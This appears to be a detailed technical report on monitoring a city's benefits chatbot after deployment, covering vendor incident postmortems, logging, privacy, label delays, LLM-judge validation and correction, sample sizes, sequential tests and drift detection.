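Anthropic promised evaluations that would distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions of its software, and promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters and planned better tools for investigating complaints while preserving users' privacy. The city could copy part of this by sending its fixed questions through the web page that residents use. It would have to mark those conversations in the log to exclude them from the live error rate, and hide the mark from the assistant.

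### Later cases at Anthropic and elsewhere

Six weeks later, OpenAI published *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a similar account of its investigation into complaints about Codex, its programming agent. The team had seen no immediate sign of trouble in its main metrics or its own use of Codex. Engineers changed the feedback command so that they could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it. They also tested each type of hardware separately and removed some older machines that gave slightly worse results.

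The Codex team found no single large cause. One fault made answers switch language mid-sentence, but it affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Part of the problem was that users were having more sessions so long that the software had to summarise them and start afresh, and performance fell each time. The team also looked for links between users' hourly return rates and details such as software version, operating system and hardware, which was possible only because its records included them.

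Anthropic had more trouble in the spring of 2026, this time with Claude Code itself. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company made three changes that lowered quality:

- On March 4 it reduced the default amount of reasoning, because some users were facing long waits.
- On March 26 it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful.
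- On April 16 it told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more detail.

These problems did not affect the underlying model service, so testing that service alone would not have exposed them. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test missed the forgetfulness bug, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. Staff were also using versions of the product that differed from the public one, and an unrelated change hid the bug in most of their sessions. The instruction about length had passed weeks of testing, but when Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic has since promised to run broad evaluations on every change to these instructions and to have more staff use the public version.

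Other companies have disclosed less. In May 2026 OpenAI's head of Codex announced his team had fixed two issues that could explain a recent decline in GPT-5.5, but aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that no formal postmortem followed. The Chinese developer Zhipu published an account of garbled and repetitive output from its GLM-5 models on complex programming tasks under heavy load, according to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*.

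Companies choose which incidents to describe, so we can't tell from these accounts how often such faults occur. But in both of Anthropic's cases and in the Codex investigation, users complained before the company's own checks found the problem. The city should therefore put a "report this answer" button in the chat that attaches the conversation number. With that number, an engineer can look up the model version, the retrieved passage and the rest of the record.

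### When several organisations hold the logs

The city may have the conversation and the result of the claim, while its provider has the standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the tool calls. If the provider rents its language model from another company, that company may be the only one that knows which server produced the answer. Experts at NIST's workshops reported difficulty with logging across systems like this. One paper that Rao and colleagues reviewed notes that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information.

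A shared conversation number helps if every company stores it with its part of the record. The contract should specify which fields the provider must log and how quickly it must hand them over, and require notice of changes to the model, instructions or settings. Legal limits may apply. According to the same workshop report, activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not share without consent.

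The city should also record which cloud service handled each request. During the 2025 routing fault, misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two cities using the same model on the same day could therefore have had very different rates of misrouting.

Without access to the model, a deployer can still score answers, rerun fixed questions, count how often residents ask for an officer, and compare these figures before and after each change the supplier announces. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) covers a user's audit of 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. Such evidence can show that a system has started behaving differently, but the supplier usually has to find the cause.

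A supplier's status page cannot replace the city's own figures. In October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) reported that the company was investigating a potential problem, but the first notice gave neither a cause nor the share of requests affected. The page also states that its availability figures combine all customers, models and types of error, so one customer's experience may differ.

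Companies now sell many monitoring tools, and others are free and open-source. One participant in NIST's workshops asked whether anybody had assessed them. Before buying a tool, the city should check that the tool lets it define its own metrics, store each conversation's chance of selection and export the original records. The city could also start with a spreadsheet instead, which can hold 753 scored answers a month.

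### Privacy

People who ask about benefits may mention an illness, a debt or a divorce. The city can replace names with codes, store the key separately and let officers open only the conversations in the sample. It can delete the text of the other conversations once any legal storage period has passed, and keep the monthly counts and scores.

Even with names removed, the times and details of activity in a record can be enough to identify somebody, according to one paper in the NIST review. But if the software also removes the resident's income and the ages of her children, an officer can no longer tell whether the assistant's answer was right. The sensible compromise is to remove details that don't affect eligibility, such as a street address within the city, and restrict access to the rest.

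Some tools let staff study how people use a system without reading their conversations. Anthropic's Clio, for example, uses a language model to summarise each conversation and then groups similar ones, so analysts see descriptions of groups instead of individual chats. Clio's developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, and acknowledge that the tool cannot establish for certain what a user intended, as Rao and colleagues note. The city could use such a tool to learn that 3,000 residents had asked about unemployment support after a factory closed. Officers would still need to read some of the conversations to find out whether residents got correct answers.

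Strict privacy rules can slow repairs. Anthropic limits when its engineers may see users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, and in 2025 this kept them from examining many of the bad answers they needed to see. The city could ask residents who press the "report this answer" button to let an engineer read the conversation.

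## Finding out which outputs were right

The city's logs contain what the assistant told each resident, but somebody still has to work out whether it was right. After release, correct answers to check against are often scarce. They can arrive months late and take staff time to establish, and sometimes the system's own advice changes what happens next.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A bank usually learns that a card payment was fraudulent when the customer reports it, days or weeks later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait a blind period and notes that in medicine it can last months or years. By the time the labels arrive, the version of the system they describe may no longer be in use.

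*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how delayed labels affect an alarm on a mental health model. The alarm was set to go off when the model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell by more than 5%. When labels arrived a week late, the alarm lagged by several simulation steps. When they arrived a month late, it never went off. This was partly because a month took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, but a team whose system changes every few weeks is in much the same position.

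According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), an estimate from the labels that have arrived so far is biased if either the delay or which labels arrive depends on the system's decision or on the correct answer. Otherwise, the estimate is only out of date.

Statisticians call one version of this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of software that predicts what defendants will do if released on bail. Nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done. Similarly, lenders see repayments only from people whose loans they approved. Researchers have found that such data misrepresent a credit model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

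The city would have this problem if it relied on claim decisions, because residents whom the assistant wrongly told not to claim would rarely appear in them. If half of the wrong answers told residents not to claim, the city could miss about half of the errors.

### Outcomes that the system changes

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure stays up and the warning looks like a false alarm.

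Suppose the model warns about 100 patients, 80 of whom would have deteriorated without help, and treatment saves half of those 80. Only 40 patients deteriorate, so the share of warnings that seem correct drops from 80% to 40%, even though the predictions are just as good. A more effective treatment would lower that share further. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations of this effect. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and its measured share of correct warnings by about 65%, although the model had not changed.

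The opposite can also happen. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts that certain transplant patients with severe lung failure have less than a 10% chance of survival, so doctors don't offer them a machine that adds oxygen to the blood. More of them die, which makes the prediction look right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still be good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment. It also shows that a drop in measured accuracy can be a sign that the model is helping. A hospital that only compared predictions with outcomes could therefore keep a harmful model or abandon a useful one.

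Looking only at untreated patients doesn't solve the problem because, as *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) points out, they are disproportionately the ones the model considered low-risk. A hospital could avoid this bias by withholding the predictions for a random group of patients and comparing them with the rest, but the patients without predictions might miss out on timely care. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and correct the performance figures. This recovered the true performance in their simulations, but it relies on the analyst knowing every factor that influences both treatment and outcome, which no test can confirm. Evaluators can also ask experts what would probably have happened without the decision that hid the outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert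 Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) tries this on patients with uncertain neurological outcomes and evaluates those cases separately from the ones with a known result.

The benefits assistant is easier to check than any of these models. Whether a resident qualifies depends on the council's rules and her circumstances, and the assistant's answer doesn't change either of them. An officer can work out the correct answer the next morning, without waiting to see what the resident does.

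### Comparing the sources of labels

| Source | Cost | Delay | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome data | Low, once staff have linked the databases | Weeks to years | Missing for people who never act, and distorted if the system's advice changes the outcome |
| Expert review | High | Days | Experts may share a misreading of the rules, or differ in strictness |
| User complaints | Low | Hours to months | Only errors that people notice and bother to report |
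| Model judge | Low per answer, plus the cost of validation | Minutes | The same kind of mistake many times over, which may change when the judge's model does |

At five minutes each, officers would need more than 3,300 hours to check all 40,000 of a month's eligibility conversations. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports a price of $0.00156 per call to a strong model judge, so a judge could score the whole month for about $62. The actual cost would be higher, because Li's texts were short and the judge would also need to read the benefit rules, but it would still be a tiny fraction of the officers' wages.

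Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human checks among their open questions. For the city, it makes sense for officers to decide what counts as right, and for an automated judge to extend their work to more conversations if the judge proves good enough.

### How far reviewers agree

Before the city uses its officers' scores as reference labels, two officers should score some of the same answers without seeing each other's scores. Suppose they do this for 500 answers. Both accept 485 and both mark 5 as materially wrong. Each officer also marks as materially wrong 5 answers that the other accepts.

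They agree on 490 of the 500, or 98%, which sounds excellent. But of the 15 answers that at least one officer marked as wrong, they agreed on only 5. When errors are rare, two people can agree nearly all the time just by accepting nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

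Each officer marked 2% of answers as wrong. If they had picked those answers at random, they would have agreed on 96.08% of all answers (0.98² + 0.02²). Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a widely used convention, values from 0.41 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.61 as substantial.

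Both officers would have reported an error rate of 2%, so comparing their totals would not have exposed the disagreement. They should go through the 10 disputed answers with a third officer, who makes the final decision. They may find that the definition doesn't cover some cases, such as an answer that is correct but omits a deadline. The city should also keep the original scores, because agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of how consistently the officers would score the next batch.

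When people often disagree with one another, a model judge is also less useful, because it has no clear standard to match. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends combining human and model scores only if people would reach at least substantial agreement with one another. By that standard, the two officers should make their definition more precise before adding a model's scores.

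### What model judges get wrong

To validate a judge, the city has it score answers that officers have already labelled, and then calculates its sensitivity and specificity. The officers must label the answers without seeing the judge's scores. The city also needs separate labels for improving the judge's instructions, because a judge that staff have adjusted to fit 200 answers will look better on those than on new ones. Arawjo warns that this applies even to informal adjustments, such as rewording the prompt after reading the disagreements.

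In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) checked the judge built into their company's ordering agent, which takes food and drink orders by chat. People read the full transcripts of test conversations and recorded the problems. In one batch, they found nine recurring problems, but the automatic checks had caught only two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the automatic checks marked none as failed, while the reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects.

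The judge's written notes were better than these results suggest. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. Of those notes, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or in how the agent confirmed orders, but the scoring guide had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and 113 of the 114 were recorded under brand voice. The judge's scores also had no effect on whether a conversation passed, because the pass check failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. The city should therefore measure the sensitivity of its whole process, from the resident's question to the reported figure, as well as the sensitivity of the judge.

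Zhang and colleagues also found that the checks did worst on faults that could be seen only by comparing several messages. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy partway through and then asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. A benefits judge could easily make a similar mistake if a resident mentioned a lodger in her first message and the assistant ignored him in its fifth. The study covers one product and few defects, so its percentages are imprecise, but the faults in the scoring guide and the pass rule would have been just as serious in a larger study.

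A judge's scores can also agree closely with people's and still be misleading. Arawjo demonstrates this with simulated data on two versions of a tool that comments on users' practice job interviews, one of which gives shorter and better feedback. The judge scores long answers too highly, so its scores show no real difference between the versions, yet they agree closely with a sample of human scores (0.83, where 1 is perfect). Correcting the judge's scores with that same sample puts the shorter version 1.43 points ahead on a 25-point scale, close to the true difference of 1.5. If the city's provider made the assistant's answers shorter, the scores from a judge like this could show a decline that had not happened.

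A judge that works well on one model's answers may not work well on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) rates judges by adding sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1, which gives 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On mathematics questions, one judge scored 0.64 on answers from one model and 0.67 on answers from another. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.18 and 0.53. In one comparison of the two models, assuming that the judge was equally good on both led to a high-confidence result in favour of the less accurate model. The city should validate its judge again whenever the provider replaces the assistant's language model.

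The judge may also change. Li's remedy is an anchor set, a collection of human-labeled answers that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The answers and labels never change, so a lasting shift in these scores must come from the judge. In Li's tests, this method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs in which a different Gemini model had replaced it. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another. If the anchor scores and the live scores both shift at about the same time, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge, so a real decline that coincided with a judge update could go unnoticed until somebody rescored the answers.

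### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Suppose a judge scores a random 2,000 of the assistant's eligibility answers and flags 100 of them, or 5%. It has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The flagged rate is not the error rate, because the judge misses some wrong answers and flags some correct ones:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of imperfect medical tests:

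true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 2.6%

About 52 of the 2,000 answers were wrong. The judge flagged 42 of them and missed 10, and its other 58 flags were false alarms. More than half of the flagged answers were correct, even though the judge passes 97% of correct answers, because correct answers far outnumber wrong ones.

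The 95% interval around 2.6% runs from about 1.4% to 3.8%. It reflects chance in which 2,000 answers the judge saw, but not uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are never known exactly. The estimate would fall to 1.3% if the specificity were really 96% and rise to 3.8% if it were 98%. An error in sensitivity matters much less here, since a sensitivity of 70% instead of 80% would raise the estimate only to 3.0%.

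Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty. (They use "sensitivity" for correct answers and "specificity" for incorrect ones, so a reader has to swap the two before using their formulas here.) The variance of the estimate is approximately

[f(1 − f) ÷ n + r² × s(1 − s) ÷ b + (1 − r)² × c(1 − c) ÷ g] ÷ (s + c − 1)²

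where f is the flagged rate among n answers, r is the corrected rate, s is the sensitivity measured on b wrong answers, and c is the specificity measured on g correct ones. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Suppose the city had validated its judge on 50 wrong answers and 300 correct ones. The margin would then be about 2.8 percentage points, so the interval would run from zero to 5.4%. Nearly four fifths of the variance would come from uncertainty about the specificity.

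Officers would have had a narrower margin, about 1.7 points, if they had checked 350 random answers and ignored the judge. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches and find that a judge helps most when about half of the answers are wrong. By their formula, if the true error rate is 2%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than 98% on both to beat checking by hand, even if it can score unlimited answers for free. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was good enough to beat human labelling, though a judge was on an easier benchmark.

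Two other weaknesses are easier to spot. If the judge flags fewer answers than its false alarm rate predicts, the formula gives a negative error rate. If the judge flags nothing, as in the 100 ordering conversations, no correction can recover the true rate.

The correction also assumes that the judge performs equally well on all the answers it scores. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. Its intervals include the uncertainty in both rates, but the paper acknowledges that the rates might not be constant across so many pairs.

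### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to combine many easily obtained scores with a few reliable ones. The judge scores every case, and people score a random subset. The estimate is the judge's average score over all cases, plus the average of the human score minus the judge's score on the subset.

Suppose the judge scores all 40,000 eligibility conversations and flags 5%. Officers label a random 800 of them, with these results:

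| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer marks as wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Officer accepts | 23 | 757 | 780 |
| Total | 39 | 761 | 800 |

If a wrong answer scores 1 and an acceptable one scores 0, the officers' average is 20 ÷ 800 and the judge's is 39 ÷ 800, a difference of −19 ÷ 800, or about −2.4 percentage points. The estimate is therefore 5% − 2.4% = 2.6%. This method doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity, or why it makes mistakes, because the labelled subset shows how far off it is on average.

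But the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, slightly worse than the 1.1 points that the officers' 800 labels would have given without the judge. The judge and the officers disagreed on 27 answers, more than the 20 that the officers marked as wrong, so the correction is noisier than an estimate from the officers' labels alone.

A later version, PPI++, fixes this by giving the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

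estimate = officers' rate + weight × (judge's rate on all cases − judge's rate on the labelled cases)

In this example the best weight is about 0.4. The estimate becomes 2.5% + 0.4 × (5% − 4.9%), or about 2.55%, and the margin falls to 0.9 points. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels a result like this is worth:

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − n ÷ N)]

Here n is the number of human labels, N is the total number of cases, and ρ² is the squared correlation between the human and judge scores. With a ρ² of 0.31, the city's 800 labels give an estimate about as precise as 1,150 labels would without the judge. The judge therefore saves officers 350 checks, or about 29 hours a month. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and giving up on a judge below 0.2, so this judge is useful but below the target.

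Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each group or version being compared. That is far too few for the city, since at a 2% error rate a sample of 30 would usually contain at most one wrong answer.

PPI++ requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of the cases the estimate covers. If the city reused January's labels in July and the error rate had changed in between, the estimate would be biased. Lee and colleagues show that the older formula, described in the previous section, would still be valid if the judge's sensitivity and specificity had not changed. Since the city's officers already label a new random sample every month, PPI++ seems the better choice for its official figure. According to Fiedler, it also performs better than the older formula when the judge is poor. The older formula is useful when the labels come from elsewhere, such as a validation set in which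 staff have deliberately included many wrong answers.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods need no current labels, and most of them use the system's own confidence. The simplest uses average confidence as the estimate of accuracy, and is one of several listed in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025). If the assistant is 98% confident on average, the estimated error rate is 2%. Another method first finds a confidence threshold on labelled data, then uses the share of new answers above that threshold as the estimate of accuracy.

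Another approach is to reweight old results to match the current mix of cases. In the earlier example, where complicated questions grew from 10% to 30% of the total, the city could have applied its old error rates for simple and complicated questions to the new mix. That would have given the new overall error rate of 2.5% without anyone checking new answers.

Such an estimate is right only if the error rate for each kind of question has stayed the same. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, such methods commonly assume that the inputs may change but the relationship between inputs and correct answers does not. When the council raises an income ceiling in July, residents may ask the same questions as in June, and an assistant still using the old rule may answer them with the same confidence. Neither method would then detect the jump in the error rate.

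Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, adding artificial changes to the data. The monitoring signals detected every change that made the transactions themselves look different, but none that altered only the link between a transaction's features and fraud. Better software would not have helped, because the signals came from the transactions, which looked the same. Fraudsters exploit this by making their payments look ordinary. A model's confidence is also least trustworthy after such a change. It tends to be too high, so estimates based on it are usually too favourable.

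Label-free estimates are still useful between monthly reviews because they take very little effort and can show within hours that the mix of questions has shifted. But the city should not use them as evidence that the assistant meets its 2% limit. The city also knows when the benefit rules change, so it can have officers check extra answers in those weeks without waiting for the estimates to show a problem.

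### OpenAI's measurements of sensitive conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI published figures on how ChatGPT handled conversations that suggested serious distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and the company combined estimates from real use with automated tests and expert ratings. The table shows its results for an update to GPT-5.

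| | Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in undesired responses in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
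| Automated test score, before and after the update | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

All the measurements show that the model improved, but they differ on how much. In the automated test on psychosis and mania, the share of failing responses fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the clinicians saw a drop of 39%. Some of this gap arises because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the automated test's baseline was an earlier GPT-5. The choice of test cases probably mattered too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. A new model will often do better on its predecessor's failures even if it has new failures elsewhere. Because the tests focus on such cases, the scores also do not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use, as OpenAI points out.

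The clinicians rated more than 1,800 responses, and pairs of ratings agreed in 71% to 77% of cases. If about half of the responses were undesirable, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between about 0.42 and 0.54. So even the specialists did not share a single standard that an automated grader could match. A score of 92% measures how well the model followed OpenAI's written guide, as another language model applied it, and some of the clinicians would presumably have disagreed with many of the individual grades.

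The estimates of how common these conversations are may be the least certain. At 0.01%, one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector caught 80% of such messages and correctly passed 99.9% of the rest. Among a million messages, it would flag 80 of the 100 with these signs and about 1,000 without them, so the flagged rate would be roughly eleven times the true one. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that small differences in method can change its figures substantially. It did not publish its detector's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders cannot correct the estimates.

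## Telling a real decline from chance

Even if officers label every answer correctly, chance can make an assistant with a steady error rate seem to get worse. Suppose they check 753 different answers each month and find 8 materially wrong in March and 15 in April. The assistant may not have changed, because the 95% interval for the difference in error rates runs from 0.3 percentage points better to 2.2 points worse. Officers would have to find about 18 errors in April before chance became an unlikely explanation.

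### How many answers to check

The figure of 753 comes from a standard formula for the size of a random sample:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the error rate the city expects, d is the margin of error it will accept, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For an expected rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.01², or about 753.

Halving the margin to half a point quadruples the sample to about 3,012 answers, which would take officers 251 hours a month at five minutes each. A higher error rate also requires a larger sample. If the true rate were 4%, a one-point margin would take about 1,475 answers. The number of conversations hardly affects the sample size. A city with 4 million eligibility conversations a month would need the same 753 answers, and adjusting for this city's 40,000 reduces the number only to 739.

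### Met, not met or undetermined

The city can compare the whole confidence interval with its limit, which gives three possible verdicts.

| Verdict | Where the 95% interval lies | Wrong answers among 753 |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Entirely at or below 2% | 0 to 7 |
| Undetermined | On both sides of 2% | 8 to 22 |
| Not met | Entirely above 2% | 23 or more |

The table uses Wilson intervals, which work better than a simple margin of error when errors are rare. March had 8 errors, a rate of 1.1%, but the interval runs from 0.5% to 2.1%, so the month is narrowly undetermined. If the city cared only about how high the rate might be, it could put the whole 5% risk on the upper side. That would lower the upper bound to about 1.9%, and March would pass. Either rule is defensible, but the city has to choose one before it sees the count.

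A sample of 753 answers identifies a bad assistant more reliably than a good one. The verdict would be "not met" about 92% of the time if the true error rate were 4%, but "met" only about 52% of the time if the true rate were 1%, half the limit. Raising that 52% to roughly 80% would take about 1,300 answers a month.

The city could also pool several months. If officers found 24 errors in 2,259 answers over a quarter, the rate would again be 1.1%, but the interval would end at 1.6% and the quarter would pass. However, pooling can hide a bad month if the other two are good.

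Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose formal tests for the same decision. They argue that hospitals mostly check AI by hand, sporadically and after something has gone wrong, and cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. One test checks whether performance has fallen below a fixed requirement, like the city's limit. Another checks whether it has fallen from its level before deployment by more than a tolerable margin. The city may need both, because an assistant whose rate of wrong answers rose from 0.5% to 1.5% would still be within the limit but would give wrong answers three times as often.

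These tests have only two outcomes, and they assume the system is good enough unless the data contradict this. A hospital that checked 20 cases would almost never find enough evidence against its system, so it would almost always "accept" that performance was adequate. With three possible verdicts, the result from such a small sample would be "undetermined". The city requires evidence that the rate is at or below 2%, so an undetermined month is not a pass.

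### The cost of looking every week

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. If the city runs one every week on a fresh sample, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

If the city tested one metric every week, it would get 2.6 false alarms a year on average. With seven metrics, it would get about 18. Staff who have investigated that many false alarms may not hurry to investigate a real decline.

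The simplest remedy, called a Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each weekly test would then use a threshold of about 0.1%, which keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm to 5% at most but makes real declines harder to detect. For organisations with many metrics, Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that instead limit the expected share of alarms that are false.

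The problem also arises when officers keep adding to a single sample. Suppose that after an undetermined result, they keep checking another 100 answers and recalculating the interval until it falls below 2%. Each recalculation gives them another opportunity to get the result they want by chance. With ten evenly spaced calculations as the sample grows, the probability that at least one ordinary 95% interval misses the true value rises from 5% to about 19%. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, note that companies often monitor their online experiments this way, although statisticians have known about the problem since the 1960s.

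### A running total of errors

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence from one answer to the next, so it can detect a decline without waiting for the end of the month. The city first chooses the change it wants to catch, such as a rise from 2% to 4%. It then scores each checked answer by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, comparing an error rate of 4% with one of 2%:

- A wrong answer adds ln(0.04 ÷ 0.02) = 0.693.
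- A correct answer subtracts 0.0206, because ln(0.96 ÷ 0.98) = −0.0206.

The total starts at zero and never falls below it. About 34 correct answers cancel one error, so the total tends to climb when errors come more often than about once in 35 answers. Six errors in quick succession would take it past 4, a reasonable level for an alarm.

| Alarm level | Average cases until an alarm, once errors reach 4% | Average cases until a false alarm, if errors stay at 2% |
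|---|---|---|
| 3 | 260 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 380 | 7,800 |
| 5 | 510 | 22,400 |

These figures use an approximation by the statistician Abraham Wald that ignores how far the last error carries the total past the alarm level, so the true figures are somewhat higher. With an alarm level of 4 and 753 answers a month, the city would learn of a doubling in about 15 days and have a false alarm about every ten months. If the assistant's true error rate were 1%, false alarms would be more than a million cases apart.

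The chart takes much longer to detect a change smaller than the one it was built for. If the error rate rose only to 2.5%, detection would take about 2,200 cases on average, or three months. Officers also have to check answers as they come in, about 25 a day. If they leave all 753 until the last day of the month, the chart will give no earlier warning than the monthly verdict.

### Intervals that allow constant checking

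An ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, as *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, recalculated after each new case. At the 95% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true value, so officers can check the results after each case and stop whenever they like.

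One way to build such a guarantee is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 2%. Her money doubles after each wrong answer and shrinks by about 2%, to 0.9796 of its previous value, after each correct one. If the true rate is exactly 2%, the bets are fair, because 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.9796 ≈ 1. If the rate is lower, she loses on average. So if the claim is true, her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. If she does reach $20, the city can reject the claim with 95% confidence, no matter how often it has checked the results. The city can produce a confidence sequence by running similar bets against every possible error rate and keeping the rates that no bet has ruled out.

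This flexibility makes the intervals wider. Howard and colleagues say they are less than twice as wide as ordinary intervals, although this depends on the method. If the city's margin doubled from one point to two, the city would need about four times as many answers to get back to one. Their simplest formula doesn't account for how rare errors are, so it would give a much wider margin, about 7.5 points after 753 answers. The city would need one of the paper's other methods, which adapt to how much the results vary.

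The logarithm of the gambler's winnings is the same running total as in the CUSUM chart, except that it can fall below zero. This makes the gambler's method much slower to detect a decline that comes late. Suppose the assistant's error rate was 1% for a year, over about 9,000 checked answers, and then jumped to 4%. The gambler would have lost nearly everything by then and would need about 15,700 more answers, or 21 months, to reach $20. The CUSUM chart would raise an alarm after about 380 answers.

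A similar delay can affect newer methods that track average performance since deployment, including those in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). These methods control false alarms even when results are checked constantly, but a long good record can dilute a recent decline in the average. The city could use the CUSUM chart for warnings and a confidence sequence to judge whether a decline is real, starting a new sequence each month.

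### Input drift without a decline, and the reverse

*Virtual drift* is a change in the inputs alone, while *real drift* is a change in how inputs relate to correct answers. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) uses these definitions and points out that nobody can observe real drift directly. People have to infer it, usually from a rise in errors.

Either a change in inputs or a loss of performance can occur without the other:

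| | Error rate stays the same | Error rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| Questions change | A factory closes and questions about unemployment support triple, but the assistant answers them as well as any others | More residents ask about complicated housing cases, which the assistant often gets wrong |
| Questions stay the same | Nothing relevant has changed | The council raises an income ceiling and the assistant still uses the old one, or the provider switches to a worse model |

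An alarm based only on the questions would go off in both cases in the top row, including the harmless one, and would miss the decline in the bottom row. The switch to a worse model involves no drift, since the questions and the correct answers stay the same.

A drift monitor can miss a known change in hospital data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* looked for shifts in the data that clinical AI models receive. Two hospitals had switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which checks blood for signs of heart damage, in February 2015, but the monitor found no shift. It did find shifts at another hospital when the numbers of two other blood tests changed. Hospitals should therefore keep a list of such changes instead of relying on software to find them.

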